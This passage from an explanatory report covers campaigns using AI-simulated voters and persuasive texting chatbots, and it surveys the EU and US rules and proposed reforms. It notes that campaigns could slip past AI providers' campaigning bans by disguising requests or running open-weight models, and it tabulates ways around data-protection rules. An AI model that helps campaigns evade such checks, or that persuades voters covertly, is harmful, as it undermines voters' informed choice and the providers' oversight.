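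The strongest evidence that campaigns use simulated voters is Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026). Unnamed Republican strategists have used Aaru to simulate pools of voters and poll them about candidates or President Trump's record, which they said was much faster and cheaper than ordinary polling. Others load polls and news stories into the platform MiroFish and ask how an event such as the end of the Iran war might affect voters. The article also says Aaru can predict how voters will respond to advertisements, but doesn't report that any campaign has used Aaru for this.

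Other reports give less detail. The Express Tribune says that one California campaign relied mainly on Aaru for its polling, but doesn't name the campaign. Key reports that Aaru boasts its technology is "used to select candidates for office". In Britain, Prime Radiant told Key it was working on a tool for a mayoral election that would use synthetic respondents, based on socio-economic data, to suggest what canvassers should talk about on each street. A street may contain only a dozen households, so a synthetic population can come quite close to describing particular people.

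Roytburg (2026), in *A 21-year-old cofounder's sales pitch to clients*, writes that Aaru simulated every voter in New York City's mayoral primary, using data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. Roytburg gives turnout as nearly two million, which fits the general election of November 2025 better than the Democratic primary, in which about 1.1 million people voted. Aaru gives its artificial voters ages, incomes and postcodes so that together they resemble the population. Creating one for each real voter therefore doesn't make each a simulation of a particular person, and an accurate total doesn't show that any of them matches one.

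When Aaru tried to simulate individuals, it could not predict what Donald Trump or the central banker Jerome Powell would do, even with decades of their public statements. "It doesn't matter how much data you have on somebody," said Ned Koh, one of the founders. A president's decisions are presumably harder to predict than a tenant's reaction to a text about rent, but a campaign has far less data on the tenant.

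One company's product is closer to the housing example. In Campaigns & Elections' *Personalized Voter Outreach Can Be the Difference Maker in ’26* (2026), David Kloiber, a former congressional candidate in Kentucky, promotes Overton Blue, a company he co-founded. It adds information about each person on a campaign's list and uses it to choose messages for that person. A veterinarian might hear about no-kill animal shelters, and someone with constant roadworks outside the house might hear about infrastructure. Kloiber says the company gets to know "each person individually", but he describes no simulated voter who answers questions or reacts to drafts, so this is microtargeting with more detailed profiles. Robert Tatterson's company does advertise "Voter Digital Twins", though an advertisement is not evidence that a campaign has used them.

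The polling company Gallup simulates individuals for research. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, by Gallup researchers Marlar and Ritter, describes interviews that the company began in autumn 2025 with about 1,000 members of its panel. Gallup is working with Simile, a company founded by some of the Stanford researchers, to turn the interviews into simulated respondents and compare their answers with real ones. Early results were close enough to justify more work, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. Gallup says it will not use simulated answers in its published estimates or present them as human, and the article mentions no work for campaigns.

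Most campaigns use AI for more mundane work. In a March 2026 survey of political consultants by their American trade association, AAPC (2026), 76% said AI had played a significant or moderate role in campaigns over the past year, up from 52% a year earlier, but most still used it for internal tasks. Some in the industry also distrust simulated answers. In Campaigns & Elections' *Synthetic Voters Aren’t Voters* (2026), Allen Porter imagines a manager who asks an AI model what undecided voters thought of last night's debate. He objects that although the answer may be correct, "no voter actually gave it".

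Sara Fagen, who worked on George W. Bush's 2004 campaign, predicts that a target audience of 20 million people will eventually get "20 million different campaigns", probably not in 2028 but perhaps in the presidential election after that (Pazzanese, 2026, *You like Ike*).

### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns have been more open about using chatbots to text voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* reports that Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used chatbots in his campaign even though he calls himself "personally pretty against AI". The chatbots work from material the campaign has approved, record what voters care about, and sometimes try to persuade voters.

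Most other figures come from the sellers. *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) includes figures from two of them. Convos says it worked with ten campaigns in 2025 and was aiming for over 100 in 2026, with about half of them signed up by July. Vector Political reports 2.5 million texts and 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which means the great majority of texts did not lead to a conversation. It also says that 5 to 10% of people respond. If every text had gone to a different person, that would mean 125,000 to 250,000 responses, so the company is probably sending several texts to each person or counting only longer exchanges as conversations.

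Marty Santalucia of Vector Political told Javaid that clients avoid publicity partly to protect their methods and partly because they don't know how the public will react. Some competitors object to the practice itself. Josh Justice, who runs a conventional texting company, thinks using generative AI to communicate with voters is unethical, even with a disclaimer.

These conversations could supply data for simulations. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that Convos tells campaigns which questions and frustrations come up most often across voters. A campaign could also keep each exchange with the person's name. If the woman sends ten texts about her rent, the campaign learns things that no voter file contains. In the Stanford study, simulations given only a fifth of each interview were nearly as accurate as those given all of it, so a long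 chat might be enough to build a useful model of someone. Nobody has reported a campaign doing this.

### When a party should rely on simulated voters

*Fake Plastic Voters*, by Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, offers parties a decision matrix with three dimensions for deciding when a simulated focus group is good enough.

Campaigns' uses of simulated voters differ in purpose, which matters most, and in the risk if the simulation is wrong. A party may want to understand how voters form and justify their opinions when they talk to one another, or only to choose between options, such as three slogans. The risk is lowest in a "sandbox", where staff use the results only to learn. It is higher for operational decisions, which affect what the party does but are limited and fairly easy to reverse. It is highest for decisions such as paid advertising and targeting, where a mistake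 can spread widely.

The third dimension, empirical grounding, is how strongly evidence about real voters supports the simulation. A chatbot with an invented character has the least. Synthetic populations and digital twins have more because they use real data. Simulations that staff correct with quick input from people rank higher still, followed by groups that mix people with AI participants, and then human groups in which AI only assists. The table simplifies what the matrix requires.

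| Purpose | Sandbox | Operational decision | High-stakes decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Choose between options** | A chatbot character or a data-based simulation | A data-based simulation, preferably corrected with human input | Human correction required, and tests on real people before deployment |
| **Understand how voters form opinions** | Human group | Human group | Human group |

Under the matrix, the housing campaign may test its ten drafts on simulated tenants and drop the weakest, but it may not use discussions among simulated tenants to learn what being a tenant means to people politically, whatever the stakes. Novelli and colleagues argue that language models are too agreeable, drift out of character and suppress minority views, so simulated discussions lack the surprises that make live ones worth holding.

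In one example, a party tests messages A, B and C on simulated swing voters, and A does best. Groups of real people then respond more strongly to B and raise doubts about A that did not appear in the simulation. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent attacking it on cost, rewrites the message and tests it again with people before buying advertisements.

Texting the winning draft to the woman counts as targeting, so the campaign would need to test it on people first. The test could show that tenants like the message, but not that it suits her better than another would. The matrix gives digital twins and synthetic populations the same level of grounding, so it doesn't settle the objection to modelling someone without consent. To address that objection, Novelli and colleagues separately call for explicit consent where the law requires it and for using as little personal data as possible.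 Karpas describes a twin as perhaps the most accurate option but the most legally fraught. In the same interview, Novelli says synthetic populations are probably acceptable, provided the party considers all three dimensions.

They propose banning three uses, however accurate the simulation: simulating another party's voters to design attacks, using simulated people to discourage groups from voting, and refining disinformation by testing it on simulated people. They admit that nothing enforces these bans. Parties also have a motive to ignore the matrix, since a faction that dislikes one result can keep running simulations until it gets a different one.

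### The housing campaign in an EU city

Suppose the council race takes place in an EU city and the campaign has the same file on the woman. Telling a language model to answer as she would is profiling under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a term that covers automated processing of personal data to predict someone's preferences or behaviour.

If the model predicts her politics, a stricter rule applies. Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing data "revealing political opinions" unless an exception applies, and in 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that this kind of protection extends to data from which someone could infer a sensitive fact. The exception for political organisations covers only members, former members and people in regular contact with them, and one old petition signature probably does not bring her into that group. The campaign would then need her explicit consent,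 or a national law that allows the processing and includes safeguards. It could argue that she made her opinion public by signing, but she disclosed only her view on evictions, not the rest of the politics the model predicts.

A case against Austria's postal service shows how European law applies when nobody sends a message. The company used social and demographic data to estimate which parties Austrians were likely to favour. One man, who had not consented to this, was offended to learn that it had linked him with a particular party. The company had not passed the estimate to anyone. An Austrian court ordered it to stop processing such data about him but refused him damages. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that an infringement entitles someone to compensation only if it harmed them, however slightly. European law therefore comes close to Young's position that modelling a person can wrong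 them before anyone acts on the model, but it does not provide compensation for that wrong alone.

The campaign would also have to tell the woman that it holds her data, normally within a month if it got the data from someone else. She could ask for a copy and object to the profiling. These rights are of little use to her if the campaign breaks the rules secretly, and if staff delete the model every night, the campaign may have nothing to show her when she asks.

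Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, most of which has applied since 10 October 2025, covers sending the message. Under Article 18, a campaign may use personal data to target online political advertisements only if it collected the data from the person herself and she explicitly and separately consented to their use for political advertising. Even then, it may not use profiling based on special categories of data, which include political opinions. Article 18 also protects people more than a year below voting age. The campaign's file does not meet the first condition, because most of it came from official records. If the simulation predicts the woman's politics, even her consent would probably not be enough.

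An email or an advertisement in an app falls under Article 18. An ordinary text message may not count as online advertising, though the GDPR would still apply. The campaign could also test its drafts on a synthetic population and publish the best-performing one to everyone, since it would not be using personal data to choose who sees which message.

A political advertisement must carry a label that identifies its sponsor and shows whether the sponsor used targeting. A notice gives further details, such as the money spent, and for targeted advertisements it must explain the main criteria and disclose whether an AI system helped with targeting or delivery. These disclosures might make the influence open enough to meet Susser and colleagues' standard if people read the notice. They would not show the woman which drafts the campaign had rejected.

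Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before these rules took effect. Meta followed in July 2025, saying the requirements were unworkable. Their withdrawal limited paid microtargeting more than enforcing Article 18 could have in the same time. It also deprived small campaigns of a cheap way to reach people, a harm that opponents such as Baiocco warn about. Campaigns can still post without paying, send emails and knock on doors, and they can use simulations to prepare for all three.

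The EU's AI Act has a rule that resembles the philosophers' accounts of manipulation. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that distort behaviour through subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The technique must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a choice they would not otherwise have made. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The ban plainly doesn't cover a true leaflet about rent. It might cover a false rumour designed to frighten the woman on polling day, but it would be hard to prove that the rumour changed her vote and that significant harm followed.

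The Act also classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are intended to influence elections or how people vote. Their suppliers must manage risks, keep records and provide for human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026, but the EU has agreed to postpone them for this category until 2 December 2027.

The high-risk entry excludes systems whose output voters do not encounter directly, such as tools that organise a campaign's logistics. If a language model writes the text a voter receives, she is directly exposed to its output. If staff write ten drafts and a simulation of her only ranks them, she sees a message written by people but not the ranking. A supplier could therefore argue that its simulator is not high-risk. A regulator could answer that the exclusion was meant for administrative tools, whereas the simulator is meant to choose the most persuasive message. No court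 seems to have decided the question.

Chatbots are easier to classify. Since August 2026, suppliers have had to design them so that people know they are talking to an AI system, unless that is already obvious. The rule does not require a chatbot to tell people that it is designed to win their vote, although Orchinik and Rand's experiments suggest that a warning about motives is what helps people resist persuasion.

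Britain has its own version of the GDPR, and its Data Protection Act 2018 gives parties more freedom. Registered parties may process data on political opinions for campaigning unless this is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress, and a person can tell them in writing to stop. A British party could therefore build a model of the woman more easily than most parties elsewhere in Europe.

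### The same campaign in an American city

An American campaign would face few limits on building the model. The United States has no general federal privacy law, and many states let campaigns obtain the voter file for political purposes while forbidding businesses to use it for marketing. Firms allied with each party provide the systems where campaigns store their data, and these systems link outside information to each person's voting record, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *How data and artificial intelligence are actually transforming American elections*. California's Consumer Privacy Act treats inferences about a person as personal information, but it exempts information from public records and applies to larger for-profit businesses, so it could cover a data supplier but not the campaign.

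Federal election law does not cover a council race. If the woman were voting for Congress, the Federal Election Commission (FEC) would have jurisdiction, but in 2024 it declined to write new rules for AI in campaign advertisements. It said that the existing ban on fraudulently posing as another candidate or party applies whatever technology someone uses. A candidate who sends a true message in their own name does not violate that ban.

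Tailoring messages to individual voters can let campaigns avoid rules written for mass communication. For example, the FEC requires political committees to identify themselves in emails when they send more than 500 "substantially similar" ones. Changing only the recipient's name would not exempt a campaign, but if software wrote a substantially different email for each voter, the campaign might never send more than 500 similar ones.

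State laws mostly deal with content. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, 28 states have laws on AI in political advertisements, most of them about disclosure. These laws typically concern fabricated images, audio or video of candidates. Javaid reports that campaigns in North Dakota and California must tell voters in the first message that they are texting with a virtual assistant, and that New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information. None of these rules would apply to the rent-cap text if a person wrote and sent it, even if a simulation chose it.

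### What AI companies allow

AI companies' own rules are stricter on paper than most American law. In January 2024, OpenAI said it would not let people build applications for political campaigning until it knew more about how effective its tools were at personalised persuasion. Its October 2025 usage policy still forbids political campaigning. Anthropic relaxed its rules on political content in September 2025 but kept a ban on targeting voters. Google's policy addresses misleading claims about democratic processes rather than campaigning in general. Axios reports that the Democratic National Committee lets its staff use Google's Gemini but not ChatGPT or Claude, though a party official said the reason was compatibility with existing tools.

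OpenAI has enforced its ban at least once, in January 2024, when it suspended the developer of a public chatbot that imitated Dean Phillips, a Democratic presidential candidate. Simulated voters used privately within a campaign would be much harder to find, because a request to answer as a 34-year-old tenant looks the same whether it comes from a campaign or a sociology student. Campaigns can also download open-weight models and run them on their own computers, where the developer can't see the requests. Losing access to the biggest models might not hinder them much, given how much a reward model improved a small model in the *Levers* experiments.

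### Between the data and the advertisement

The campaign can run thousands of trials on the model after collecting the woman's data and before sending her a message. The GDPR covers those trials because they use her personal data, but few other rules apply. The EU regulation defines political advertising to include preparing a message, but its targeting limits concern who receives the advertisement. American rules apply only once a campaign sends something, and they mostly concern what the message contains or whether a bot wrote it.

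| Rule | What brings it into play | The view it mainly answers | A way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR on political opinions** | Data about an identifiable person | Modelling without consent is a wrong | Use invented voters |
| **EU limits on targeting** | An online advertisement aimed with personal data | Modelling without consent, and harm to democracy | Use canvassers or broadcast the message |
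| **EU labels and notices** | A published advertisement | Harm to democracy, and manipulation by hidden influence | None for paid advertisements, but rejected drafts stay secret |
| **AI Act ban** | A technique that impairs decisions and does harm | Manipulation that damages reasoning | Send true messages chosen for their effect |
| **State rules on chatbots** | A conversation with a voter | Manipulation by hidden influence | Have a person send what the software chose |

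None of these rules addresses Klenk's complaint that a campaign doesn't care whether it gives the woman a good reason, and it is hard to see how a law could punish that indifference. The main legal support for the view that tuning is ordinary persuasion is the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects political speech more strongly than almost any other kind.

Testing messages on a synthetic population avoids most of the European rules, although the survey data behind it may still be personal. If staff then look up which real voters match a simulated tenant, they are using personal data again, but a regulator would have to see both steps to notice. If the campaign texts the message that tested best to every tenant, the EU restricts how it selects the tenants but not how it tested the message.

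### Proposals for reform

The broadest proposal is to ban campaigns from using personal data for targeting. This would address the consent objection and much of the worry about private promises, but in the United States it would probably fail in court. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that barred drug companies from using records of individual doctors' prescriptions in marketing without the doctor's consent. The companies had used the records to tailor their sales pitches, much as a campaign would use a voter's file. The Court objected that the state had singled out marketers while letting others use the same data. A privacy law that applied to everyone would have a better chance than one aimed at campaigns.

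Legislators could instead require consent before anyone simulates an identifiable person for political purposes. This rule would cover the gap because it would apply when a campaign builds or questions the model. But it would regulate something close to thinking. The law would have to treat a computer model differently from a volunteer who plays the woman, probably on the ground that others can copy and sell the model. The rule would be hardest to enforce against a campaign that pastes a voter's details into a private chatbot, and easier to enforce against companies that sell voter twins, because they have to advertise.

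A public archive of campaign messages, including texts and emails, would most directly address the harm to democracy. In Titova's model, making all advertisements public removes the challenger's advantage. Reporters could also catch a candidate who promised tenants a rent cap and homeowners a building freeze. The archive would include messages regardless of what software produced them, so nobody would have to prove that a campaign had used a simulation.

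Courts have upheld disclosure rules more readily than bans. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down limits on corporate election spending but upheld federal disclosure rules for political advertisements. However, the Court had ruled in 1995 that an Ohio woman had the right to hand out anonymous leaflets about a school tax, and in 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland from making newspapers publish and keep records of online political advertisements. An archive requirement would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it applied to large campaigns rather than to publishers or individual citizens.

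An archive of individually tailored messages could also expose the people who received them. If Overton Blue's clients had to publish what they sent to the vet, neighbours might recognise the recipient. An archive could replace names with broad groups, but a message written for one person may still identify that person. It could publish the promises and claims and withhold the personal details, but somebody would have to edit the messages.

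Labels cost less and restrict less speech, but experiments with pop-up warnings found that telling people an advertisement targets them barely changes how persuasive they find it. Labels are still worthwhile to anyone who thinks voters have a right to know how a campaign chose its message. For chatbots, a useful label would name the campaign and disclose that the program is trying to win a vote. Mila's *Closing the Regulatory Gap*, a brief from a Canadian AI institute, treats persuasive chatbots as a new problem for political advertising law. It cites an online experiment during Canada's 2025 federal election in which at least one in 13 voters switched after a brief conversation with a chatbot. This supports rules for chatbots more than rules for simulations, because the experiment tested conversation and not messages tuned on a model of the voter.

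Record-keeping is the proposal that best suits the trials themselves. Novelli and colleagues recommend that parties document how they designed each simulation, have one team commission it and another interpret it, and bring in outside auditors for high-stakes uses. A law could require large campaigns and their suppliers to keep the drafts, the scores and the kinds of data they used. Auditors could then check whether a campaign had knowingly chosen a false draft because it scored higher, which would be evidence of the indifference that Klenk describes.

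A government could use such a law to read its opponents' plans. To prevent this, auditors would have to be independent of ministers and keep the records sealed until after the election, perhaps opening them only after a complaint. Even so, a campaign willing to break the rule could run its trials on a private laptop and record nothing. The requirement would mainly affect established parties and commercial suppliers, which have reputations and contracts to lose.
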